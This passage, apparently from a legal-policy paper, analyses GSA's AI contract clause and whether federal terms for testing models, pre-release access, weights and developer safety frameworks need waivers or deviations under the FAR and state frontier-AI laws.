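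The final clause also appears to keep access to successor models. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes it as combining notice of model changes, access to the successor, and tests that the buyer runs itself. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure when they renew contracts, but without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

It is less clear whether GSA kept the restriction on refusals, which was part of the March license. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license in the June draft (PSC, 2026), and Will's news summary does not list the restriction among the final terms. Both facts suggest that GSA removed or narrowed it, but a summary may omit terms that are still in the clause. Even without the restriction, the clause overrides a developer's usage policy wherever the two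 conflict.

GSA narrowed the scope again in the final version. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies it as covered. It expressly applies to document and productivity tools with AI features, so an agency buying ordinary office software may now need the clause if a language model is a material part of the product.

### The argument over commercial practice

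The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales under GSA contracts, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that the June draft still departed from common commercial practices.

Other objections focused more on whether companies could comply. PSC asked GSA to clarify the scope, narrow the data and intellectual property terms, and phase in the requirements. It also asked GSA to revise duties that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not carry out. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that installs its model for an agency, and so no practical way to accept the clause or supervise that company.

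Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to the June draft. Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, highlights the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, proposed a narrower approach, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

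GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. Subcontractors now have to accept the clause only if they handle government data, whereas the June draft assigned duties by role. Contractors do not have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for models whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. Models that publish only their weights are not exempt, so Nvidia and other open-weight developers got only part of what they wanted.

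A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was revising the clause to "improve commercial workability", reduce duplicated compliance work and clarify what contractors must do. This responds to the complaint that sellers could not comply, but it does not establish that the terms are customary. For example, a seller may find a secret government benchmark workable even if none of its private customers has a right to run one.

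The precedence term is especially hard to defend as customary under GSA's own rules. Those rules define a commercial supplier agreement as terms "customarily offered to the public" by sellers, and the AI clause overrides such an agreement when the two conflict. GSA already overrides some license terms in its contracts, usually because a federal agency cannot lawfully accept them. The AI clause also overrides terms that an agency could lawfully accept but does not want.

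Under the old FAR 12.302(c), the coalition's objection would have been a serious legal problem for GSA. GSA might have had to argue that its deviation also served as a waiver, a question GAO left open in *Verizon Wireless*. Under the new Part 12, the objection matters mainly as policy advice and as support for an argument based on section 3307. The commenters still persuaded GSA to make substantial changes, though Part 12 did not require it to match market practice.

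### The authority behind the deviation

GSA adopted the clause on September 28 by updating memorandum RGO-2026-01. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, first signed the memorandum in January to cover the agency's whole rewrite of its acquisition supplement. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) cites section 5 of Executive Order 14275 and OMB memorandum M-25-26. Both are about simplifying procurement rules, and neither is an obvious source for new duties on AI developers.

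The memorandum allows GSA to add new language through a deviation only to match the FAR Council's model text or when the language is "required via E.O. or OMB memorandum". The first ground offers little support for the AI clause, since no clause title in the Council's table mentions AI. The clause therefore depends on what the executive orders and OMB memoranda on AI require.

The memorandum's instructions in the July 16 version, which predates the final AI clause, contain no finding about customary commercial practice. They do not compare GSA's terms with private contracts or explain why commercial terms would be inadequate, and the FAR did not require GSA to do either. The June draft's instruction to contracting officers, as quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, expressly covered commercial products and services, while the March draft had referred only to "Artificial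 Intelligence capabilities". The added words put the clause clearly within the FAR's exception for clauses in agency supplements.

GSA's supplement has its own table of clauses for commercial contracts and requires contracting officers to use "only" those. In July, the table included clauses on supply chain risk and supplier agreements but not the AI clause. A developer could therefore argue that this limit conflicts with the supplement's instruction to use the AI clause, although the more specific instruction would probably prevail. Adding the AI clause to the table would remove any doubt that officers should use it in commercial purchases.

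This approval process was fairly light for such an important clause. Koses approved the deviations himself, and they depart from GSA's supplement rather than the FAR. The clause can still apply to purchases by agencies across the government through the Schedule, but it does not automatically cover contracts that the Defense Department or another agency signs outside GSA's arrangements.

Public comment was a more substantial check. The March process would not have met 41 U.S.C. 1707, because GSA gave notice on the Schedule's website instead of in the Federal Register and allowed only 28 days for comment, even after the extension. The June notice allowed 47 days, and the clause took effect 124 days after publication, about twice the required wait. GSA therefore has a good argument that it complied with the statute even though it used a deviation. A developer could respond that GSA never sought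 comment on the final wording, including the broader right to suspend use, but most of the final terms developed from the published draft.

GSA still plans a formal rulemaking but had not announced dates for it as of early October. In the meantime, the public can submit feedback through GSA's page on the overhaul. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, and Koses encourages readers to compare them using AI tools.

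### What Executive Order 14319 can support

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy a language model only if it follows two "unbiased AI principles": it must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and ideologically neutral. The order also requires agencies to put these requirements in their contracts. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor didn't fix noncompliance within a reasonable period, the agency must charge the vendor for decommissioning costs.

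In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. Agencies were to update their procurement procedures by March 11, 2026, five days after GSA published its first draft. OMB asks agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, and to make sure users can report problematic outputs.

This gives GSA strong support for the terms on truthfulness and documentation and for the decommissioning costs. It also supports tests for bias and false statements, because an agency can hardly enforce the principles if it isn't allowed to check the model's answers. In June, GSA added a chance to fix a problem before termination, which brought the clause closer to the order's terms.

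But GSA also weakened these terms the most. Contractors now have to use only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and the final text drops the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes show how "unworkable" the order's requirement is. Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, reports her comments and civil society groups' concerns about what remains. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" as a pretext for rejecting vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did.

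The order is a poor basis for most of the safety terms. A model can answer factual questions accurately and without political bias and still help a user attack a computer network, so testing for that danger does not enforce either principle. Requiring notice of weakened guardrails does not enforce them either, unless the change also makes the model less truthful or more biased. A right to suspend use "at any time" also goes beyond what the order needs, since an agency could enforce the principles with a right to suspend use after a failed test.

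The order only partly supports the restriction on refusals. Its second principle might justify overriding a developer's policy that made a model withhold facts for ideological reasons, but it would not justify overriding a policy against helping with weapons or surveillance. The order also only partly supports the precedence term. The clause must prevail over a license that would prevent the agency from applying the order, but the order gives no reason to override the license on unrelated matters.

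Other OMB memoranda partly support the clause. The March draft justifies requesting documentation about a system's performance and risks by citing M-25-21, which requires agencies to complete impact assessments for certain uses of AI. It also cites M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems. An agency that must assess a system's risks has a practical need to test it and to know when it changes. But M-25-21 mainly imposes duties on agencies and does not require this clause, so its support is indirect. Under section 3307, an OMB memorandum also counts as a legal ground for a clause only as far as it implements a statute or an executive order.

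The executive-order route offers little support for a stricter safety clause unless a president writes a new order. Order 14319 does not require pre-release testing, so it cannot support T2. It is an even worse basis for T3, because it directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. It also does not call for developers to maintain a policy on severe risks, the subject of the F clauses.

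A new executive order could change this quickly. The FAR Council's 2026 clause on "DEI discrimination" followed an executive order and requires contractors to provide information, reports and access to their books and records, according to GSA. A president could require access for AI safety testing the same way, and the clause would apply at every agency that adopted the Council's text.

Combining the terms in one clause may protect the safety provisions for now. Because GSA's clause partly implements Order 14319, a buying office could not simply waive it as inconsistent with customary practice. To drop the guardrail notice for a favored developer, an office would have to argue that it could waive that paragraph alone, which the FAR does not clearly allow. If a later president revoked the order, this protection would largely disappear, although the clause would stay in the supplement until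 GSA removed it.

The clause is weakest legally where it requires contractors to pass its terms down to subcontractors, which section 3307 restricts. A developer that sells through a reseller could accept the terms on truthfulness but object that neither law nor commercial practice supports the safety tests. GSA could answer that both sets of terms use the same testing system and that separating them would be impractical. That argument is reasonable in practice, but section 3307 limits subcontract clauses more firmly than clauses in the main contract.

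### How the clause reaches existing contracts

The clause applies to solicitations issued on or after October 19, and contracting officers could use it earlier. For contracts already in force, GSA leaves the decision to the contracting officer. The rules in Koses allow the officer to add a new GSA clause to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", so the contractor must receive something of value in return. The contractor must also agree in writing.

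GSA changes Schedule contracts through refreshes because negotiating separately with every company would take a long time. In a refresh, it updates the standard solicitation for new sellers and sends existing contractors a mass modification with the same changes. GSA originally planned to use Refresh 31 to add the AI clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) criticized how little time this process allowed for comment.

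After the delay, GSA moved the clause to Refresh 34, which it scheduled for November 6, with a webinar for contractors on October 26. A mass modification is quicker to send than hundreds of individual ones, but a contractor can refuse it and keep its existing terms until the contract comes up for extension. In the meantime, agencies can order from a competitor that accepted the clause, and for most sellers that pressure will matter more than the legal right to refuse.

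A developer whose model agencies cannot easily replace has more bargaining power. It could ask for changes in return for signing, such as limits on how often the government runs its tests or clearer confidentiality rules for the results. Because the clause applies to the whole Schedule, GSA would then have to offer the same changes to everyone or explain why one company received better terms.

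## Whether a clause giving access to test a model needs special approval

GSA's clause gives the government a right to assess language models, but only under contracts that GSA administers. An agency buying a model any other way starts from the general terms in 52.212-4, which already let the government test what it buys, so much of clause T1, on testing the delivered model, needs no approval. T2 and T3 would give the government access that developers do not normally sell to anyone, and an agency would usually need formal approval to add them.

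### What the inspection paragraph allows

Paragraph (a) of the codified 52.212-4 covers inspection and acceptance. The same wording is now paragraph (b) in the November 2025 text of the clause, which the Department of Energy (2026) reproduces. The seller may tender, or present as ready for acceptance, only items that conform to the contract. The government may "inspect or test any supplies or services that have been tendered for acceptance". If an item fails, the government can require the seller to repair or replace it, or to perform the service again, at no extra charge. If that doesn't solve the problem, the government can seek a lower price.

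The paragraph does not restrict the subject or method of a test or require the government to give notice or share its questions, so an agency could test a model with a thousand secret questions before accepting it. But a bad result gives the agency a remedy only if it shows that the model does not conform to the contract. Suppose an agency buys a model to answer questions about tax forms and finds that it will also help a user write malware. Unless the contract has a requirement about malware, the model still conforms, and the agency cannot demand a fix.

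The paragraph also fits a shipment of goods better than a hosted model. After acceptance, the government must use its rights within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect. It must also act before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. Developers update hosted models often, so one could argue that a model accepted in March has changed substantially by June. The agency's best answer is that the developer tenders the service again in each billing period, which would renew the right to test. That reading is sensible, but the paragraph's wording leaves it uncertain, so a T1 clause that allows testing throughout the contract would be worth having.

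Under *12.402 Acceptance* in the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard paragraph is based on the assumption that the government will rely on the seller's assurances, which generally suits noncomplex products and services. For complex products, or those used in critical applications, the contracting officer must add other inspection procedures in an addendum. A frontier model that screens benefit claims or looks for weaknesses in a power grid would seem to be both complex and used in a critical application. The rewritten Part 12 has no equivalent instruction, so an agency that uses it has lost a good argument for a more detailed testing term.

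### What developers' licenses allow

A developer's license can restrict some of the testing that the inspection paragraph allows. GSA approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement on April 30, 2026, and its terms mostly favor ordinary testing. The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether the model's output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose, so it would be hard for OpenAI to object when an agency does this systematically.

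Several other terms in the agreement help a tester. The customer owns the output. OpenAI may not train models on the customer's questions or the model's answers unless the customer agrees, which helps keep a benchmark useful, but it may still use them to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. An authorized user can be a consultant, an agent or anyone else the customer permits to use its account, so an agency could bring in an outside evaluator, as T1 requires, by giving each tester a separate login.

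The agreement's list of restrictions does not mention benchmarking, but it requires customers to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which an agency should check before it asks a model for dangerous material. Customers may not circumvent rate limits, so a large automated test has to fit within the agency's allowance or the agency has to buy more. They also may not reverse engineer the service, which includes trying to extract the model or discover its underlying components.

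The most important restriction for safety testing is the ban on trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Sending plainly worded requests for malware and counting the refusals doesn't bypass anything, although the usage policies may still apply. The license does forbid disguising the requests to defeat the model's safeguards. An attacker would do this, so a test that leaves it out could seriously overstate how safe the model is.

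An agency that breaks this rule could be liable for indirect losses, because OpenAI's agreement normally excludes that liability but not when a customer breaches the restrictions. OpenAI can also ask the agency to suspend a user whose activity creates a credible risk of harm, and can suspend the account if the agency doesn't act promptly. A convincing red-team exercise could easily look like such a risk. GSA's version of 52.212-4 bars suppliers from suspending the government's rights on their own "except as allowed by this contract". But OpenAI's agreement is part of the contract, so this clause may not protect the testers.

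OpenAI's public business agreement holds private customers to the same ban on reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's terms, which GSA approved for the Schedule in 2025, also make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose, and they prohibit reverse engineering and using the service to build a competing product. Anthropic's agreement for schools repeats these terms. The Schedule terms predate President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, an order GSA publicly supported, so they may no longer be current for an agency buying Claude now.

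If the license and the inspection paragraph conflict, the license prevails, just as it does over the standard warranty. The November 2025 text keeps that order of precedence. The inspection paragraph's general right to "test" is therefore a weak defense for testers who broke a specific license rule against bypassing safeguards.

The rewrite made it easier to override a license. Under the old rule, an agency put an unusual term in an addendum, which had the same rank as the license, so the agency had to state which would prevail. In the new order of precedence, "other contract clauses" rank above addenda, so a testing term outranks the license if the agency incorporates it as a clause. The agency should still state expressly that the testing clause prevails, because OpenAI's agreement treats any terms in a customer's purchase order as void, and in a federal purchase of up to $9 million the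 purchase order is the government's offer.

### When T1 needs approval

An agency needs neither a new clause nor approval for ordinary testing of the delivered model. It can rely on the inspection paragraph before acceptance and on its license as a user afterwards. It may still want to record that it can test at any time, that outside evaluators may take part, and that it need not disclose its test questions.

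Such a term has good support in the market, at least for the first two points. Developers tell customers to check the model's output, and OpenAI lets customers authorize outsiders to do so. Under the old FAR 12.302, an agency could record this evidence and add the term without a waiver. Under 12.205 of the model text, an agency can write the term into the inspection paragraph, which is not one of the seven protected paragraphs. This counts as tailoring because the paragraph already covers testing. The same words in a separate clause would require a deviation, unless the agency's supplement directs contracting officers to use the clause.

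The agency should keep the consequences of a test separate from the right to run one. Much of the industry's objection to GSA's March draft was about consequences. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a sellers' association, complained in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that a company could fail a secret benchmark, lose its contract and owe the cost of removing its system. It asked GSA to drop the assessment term or use published standards. A secret test that only informs the agency's own decisions is much easier to defend as customary, because any customer can run one without telling the developer.

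Permission to attack the safeguards is harder to obtain, and the license terms are good evidence that customers do not normally have it. A developer may give some large customers written permission for controlled red-teaming, and an agency should ask about this in its market research. If it finds comparable permissions in private contracts, it can treat the term as customary. Without that evidence, it would have needed a waiver under the old rule and needs a deviation under the new one. The request should be modest, since the agency mainly needs the developer to let specified testers try to defeat the safeguards without suspending their accounts.

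### Testing before release

The inspection paragraph gives the government no access to an unreleased model, because the developer has not tendered it. In many noncommercial contracts, the government may inspect supplies while the contractor is still making them. Part 12 instead relies on the seller's quality assurance, meaning the checks the seller runs before delivering a product.

Section 3307 of the U.S. Code requires the FAR to let a seller of commercial products use its existing quality assurance system, as far as practicable, in place of any government inspection or testing that would otherwise have to take place before tender. The statute has no comparable provision for services. The provision for products lets the seller's system replace a required government test, but it does not forbid the government to test for other reasons.

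The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) also covers services. Section 12.105 of *FAR Overhaul*, which replaces the FAR's *12.208 Contract quality assurance*, keeps the old rule on services. For products, it drops the exception for market custom and directs agencies to use the seller's system "to the maximum extent practicable".

| | Old 12.208 | New 12.105 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Rely on the seller's system, unless the market customarily allows inspection during production | Let the seller use its system, as far as practicable |
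| Services | Rely on the seller for all testing before tender | The same |

The new wording on products is probably better for an agency that wants T2. The agency no longer has to find private buyers who inspect unfinished models, but it does have to explain why relying on the developer's tests alone is not practicable. It could point to a risk the developer cannot assess, such as the model's effect on a classified network.

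The rule on services is less flexible than the rule on products, so the classification of a hosted model matters. OpenAI's agreement describes its services to federal customers as "commercial computer software", which points toward the rule on products and its looser limits on testing before delivery. OpenAI presumably chose that label for the protection that the FAR gives software sellers. The label in a contract is not conclusive, but a developer that calls its offering a service would have a stronger objection to T2.

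Section 12.105, like the old rule, should not block an agency that wants early access only to prepare its own defenses, as in the T2 waiver draft. If the agency wants access to decide whether to accept the model, the section applies directly.

The Defense Logistics Agency, a large buyer, applied the old rule through its supplement, the DLAD. Under Subpart 12.2 of the DLAD, an inspection practice counted as customary if market research showed that the industry "at least sometimes" used it for the same or similar items. If the government needed to test before tender and the testing did not meet that standard, the contracting officer requested a waiver under 12.302(c). The DLAD did not require a separate deviation from 12.208, which suggests that a waiver might have been enough for T2, although another agency or GAO could have taken a stricter view.

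Alternate I, the version of the standard terms that agencies use when they pay for labor by the hour, has a broader testing right. It lets the government test materials and services at all places and times before acceptance. If the tests take place on the contractor's premises, the contractor must provide reasonable facilities and help. An agency might use this version to hire engineers who connect a model to its systems. The right would not help much with T2, because it covers only what the contractor furnishes under that contract. An agency also cannot choose hourly terms just to gain this right, since Part 12 allows them only for services commonly sold that way.

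The market offers some access to unfinished products. Under OpenAI's terms, customers may use beta services, which include previews, early access and evaluation versions, at their own risk. These services do not go through the same security measures and audits as finished ones. OpenAI decides what to offer and when, so the terms give customers no right to early access. An agency could accept an offer of beta access without adding T2.

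Under OpenAI's addendum for FedRAMP, the government's security authorization program for cloud services, federal customers' access to newly released features "may be delayed or limited" to meet the program's requirements. A clause that gives testers access before release would therefore have to address where they can run the tests. They might need to use the developer's ordinary commercial system, without government data, until the secure version has the new features.

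T2 also needs a workable definition of a new model. The Coalition for Government Procurement pointed out that cloud providers update models continuously, and that a contractor using someone else's model often doesn't know about small changes. A right to test every update before release could delay routine repairs. A clause limited to new major versions, or to models above a stated capability threshold, would be easier for a developer to accept and for an agency to justify.

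### Whether outside testing has become customary

Frontier developers now give some outside organizations far more access than their standard licenses allow. The government's own testing arrangements began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it kept working with both companies. That September, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent. CAISI later found two security vulnerabilities in the released version.

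On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

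OpenAI followed in mid-November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An agency could argue that these agreements have made outside testing customary. Only a few companies sell frontier models, and two of the most important now allow independent testing, which could be enough under GAO's reasoning in *Cellco*. The Defense Logistics Agency's "at least sometimes" standard would be even easier to meet. The agency could add that the agreements are formal and continuing and involve leading companies, so a developer can hardly call outside testing foreign to its business.

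The argument fails mainly because the evaluators are not customers. Customary commercial practice concerns the terms on which companies sell to private buyers. In *Cellco*, T-Mobile provided the disputed services to paying businesses. METR does not get its access to Anthropic's internal work by buying Claude, and a bank that buys Claude does not get that access. The agreements show how developers deal with evaluators, which is a different market practice from the one Part 12 refers to.

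CAISI's agreements are weaker evidence still, because CAISI is a federal body and *Red River* discounts dealings with the government as evidence of custom.

The private agreements also differ from T2 on the point developers probably care about most. They let the developer choose the evaluator, agree to the scope and remove confidential material from reports, whereas under T2 the government names the evaluator. Since a general resemblance was not enough in *Verizon Wireless*, a developer could easily use these differences to reject the comparison. OpenAI's agreement also gives federal customers only the rights it grants all other customers, which do not include a right to test unreleased models.

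So the better view is that pre-release testing by outsiders is an established practice among leading developers but not a customary term of sale. That could change, and the most useful evidence of a change would be a contract that gives a bank, an insurer or a hospital group the right to test new models early. A cloud company that resells a model may also need access before launch to prepare its systems. A contract granting that access would be commercial, but it would be weaker evidence because the access is for selling the model rather than evaluating its risks.

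The evaluator agreements are more useful to an agency that accepts that T2 is unusual. They are evidence that developers can let outsiders see sensitive work without publishing trade secrets, which counters the objection that T2 is impracticable. They also include terms the agency could copy, such as a right for the developer to request narrow redactions. The agency could reduce the conflict further by choosing evaluators to whom the developer already gives access.

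T2 needed a waiver under the old rule. Under the new rule, it needs an individual or class deviation, unless an agency supplement directs contracting officers to include T2. If the agency wants to use the early test for acceptance, the deviation should also cover 12.105.

### Weights and internal documentation

The software rule that kept internal documentation out of the T2 waiver draft is also an obstacle to T3. Under that rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software*, sellers generally do not have to furnish technical information that they do not customarily give the public. They also generally do not have to give the government rights to use, modify, reproduce or disclose the software "except as mutually agreed". Agencies acquire commercial software under the licenses that sellers customarily offer the public, as long as those licenses are lawful and meet the government's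 needs. The rewrite moved this rule to section 12.107 almost unchanged.

A developer's internal documentation, such as unpublished test results, training records and risk assessments, falls under the rule on technical information because it describes the developer's software and is not normally public. The Coalition for Government Procurement told GSA that model providers generally do not disclose model internals or their own testing frameworks, and that contractors who resell the models cannot make the providers do so. The association was arguing for its members, but the developers' contracts give little reason to doubt it on this point.

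Without T3, an agency can still ask for documents that developers share with customers, and it can read the system card and other published material. OpenAI will provide its latest independent audit reports once a year, on written request and in confidence. These cover its security policies and controls, so they would help an agency judge whether someone could steal its data. They would be of little use for judging whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

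Weights are harder to classify because they may be either technical information about the software or part of the software itself. If they are part of the software, the agency would be asking for a right to use and reproduce software, which section 12.107 allows by mutual agreement. The agency could negotiate for weights with a willing developer, but it generally could not make handing them over a condition of the sale. If the developer already publishes the weights, the agency can download them.

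The inspection paragraph does not give an agency access to a model's weights when the developer sells hosted access. It covers only what the developer tenders, which is answers from the model rather than a copy of it. An agency also could not avoid section 12.107 by calling the weights technical data, because under section 12.106, agencies buying commercial products acquire only the technical data that sellers customarily provide to the public.

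The word "generally" in section 12.107 leaves some room for exceptions. An agency with an unusually strong need, such as running a model on an isolated military network, might argue that its purchase qualifies. The Defense Department has a firmer rule in *Subpart 227.72* of its supplement, under which sellers "shall not be required" to furnish nonpublic technical information about commercial software, except for information about certain modifications. If the department pays a developer to adapt a model, it may therefore have a better claim to documents about the adaptation than to anything about the original model.

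METR's position at Anthropic is the closest private parallel to T3, because its staff can see internal material. But giving testers access inside the company is much less risky for a developer than handing over a copy of the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. If an agency needs to examine weights, it should ask for supervised access on the developer's systems. Such a term is still unusual, but it gives testers most of what they need and makes the justification much more credible.

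T3 therefore needs more approval than T2 does. Under the old rule, the agency would have needed a waiver for the unusual term and probably a deviation from 12.212, because a waiver under 12.302(c) excused only a departure from customary practice. Under the new rule, one deviation can cover both the added clause and section 12.107. If T3 were in an agency supplement, the agency could include the clause without a deviation, but the rule on technical information would still apply.

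A deviation can set the software rule aside because section 3307 contains no equivalent rule, but section 3307's limit on unlisted clauses still applies to T2 and T3. A deviation also does not oblige a developer to sell. For T3 in particular, getting the developer to sign may be harder than getting the approval.

The table lists the approval each clause would need. An agency can approve a deviation for a single contract itself, but a class deviation generally needs the FAR Council's consent.

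| Clause | Position without the clause | Codified FAR | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, ordinary tests of the delivered model | Allowed | No waiver | No approval if the agency tailors the inspection paragraph |
| T1, tests that bypass safeguards | Typically barred by the license | Waiver, unless private customers have similar permission | Deviation or supplement clause; tailoring if private customers have similar permission |
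| T2, tests before release | Only if the developer offers access | Waiver, and possibly a deviation from 12.208 for acceptance testing | Deviation or supplement clause, plus a deviation from 12.105 for acceptance testing |
| T3, internal documentation | Only what the developer gives other customers | Waiver, and probably a deviation from 12.212 | Deviation that also covers 12.107 |
| T3, weights | Only if the developer publishes or agrees to share them | Waiver, and probably a deviation from 12.212 | Deviation that also covers 12.107 |

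## Whether a clause requiring a safety framework needs special approval

Many developers already publish a safety framework, and state laws increasingly require it. Clause F1, which requires a developer to maintain a published framework, would therefore change commercial practice much less than T2 or T3, because developers rarely promise customers access to unreleased models. But developers publish these frameworks for regulators and the public, and apparently do not promise them to customers. F2 adds notice of changes and incidents, and F3 adds certified compliance or an outside audit, so both are harder to defend as customary than F1.

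### What the published frameworks commit developers to

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) lists capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections. But the goals in the company's safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its industry-wide recommendations.

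Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Since OpenAI decides what is sufficient, a customer would find it hard to prove a breach.

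Both companies also publish a second document for legal purposes. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A clause that refers only to "the developer's safety framework" could therefore mean either document. The difference matters because California can penalize a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but probably not for breaking a separate voluntary policy.

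No known public customer contract makes a safety framework a term of sale. Anthropic's policy comes closest, assigning an officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review stops a customer's terms from undermining the policy but does not let the customer enforce it. Large companies may have negotiated such terms in private, so an agency should ask about them in its market research.

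### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must address, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from using models inside the company. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for not following them.

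The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share much of their wording. The RAISE Act requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
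| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The same | The same |
| Developers that must publish a framework | Annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | The same | The same |
| Material change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
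| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation, and the Illinois bill had the same limits when it passed the Senate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

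These laws do not require everything a federal buyer might want from a framework. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer does not have to plan for harm that an agency might cause by using a model lawfully. They also exclude any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, so an agency could buy a very capable model that its developer's legally required framework does not cover.

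### Whether a legal duty can be a customary term

An agency defending F1 can say that every large developer covered by SB 53 has to publish a framework, so the clause only repeats what the developer already does. F1 would add almost no burden for such a developer. The agency can also say that the practice is older than the laws, because legislators in both California and New York found that the major developers had voluntarily established these frameworks as "an industry best practice".

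A developer can answer that Part 12 is about the terms companies negotiate with their buyers, such as warranties and discounts. A bank buying access to a model does not negotiate for compliance with SB 53. The developer owes that duty to the public, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking it. If F1 were in the contract, the government could terminate for cause when the developer withdrew its framework, a right the bank would not normally have.

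None of the protest decisions described earlier involved conduct that a regulator required, so they help only by analogy. *Cellco* favors the agency most, because GAO accepted the practice of one major carrier, T-Mobile, in a market of three, and here every large developer has a safety framework. But T-Mobile provided the disputed services to paying customers, while a developer publishes its framework for anyone to read.

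*Verizon Wireless* favors the developer, because GAO compared the wording of the clauses and rejected one that was only broadly similar. A state-law duty to publish a document differs from a contractual promise even more than the Air Force's pricing clause differed from GSA's. *Orlans* also favors the developer. The Department of Agriculture lost partly because it had not asked how private customers structured their prices, and an agency that showed GAO only published frameworks would make a similar mistake.

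*Red River* is less useful to the developer than it may seem, because the states are acting here as regulators, not customers, and their rules apply to a developer whoever its customers are. The developer could still argue that if a federal agency cannot create a commercial custom through its own contracts, a state should not be able to create one by law. But a practice that companies follow in all their private business is at least evidence about the commercial market, whatever first caused it.

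The developer has the better argument about frameworks in general, but a narrow version of F1 can withstand that argument because commercial contracts ordinarily include a promise to obey the law. The codified 52.212-4 already requires the contractor to obey the state laws that apply to its performance. It is debatable whether a duty to publish a company-wide framework applies to the performance of one contract. A narrow F1 would settle that point while adding little to the developer's existing obligations.

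Section 3307 also allows clauses based on law, but these state laws do not give the agency that ground because they regulate developers and do not govern what a federal agency buys. They could also lose effect, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An agency should therefore record developers' voluntary practice in its file as well as their legal duty.

### Two versions of F1

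The first version below probably fits customary practice. It assumes that the contractor is also the developer.

> The Contractor shall keep on its public website any frontier AI framework that applicable law requires for the model delivered under this contract. The Contractor may revise the framework as the law allows.

The second version does not fit:

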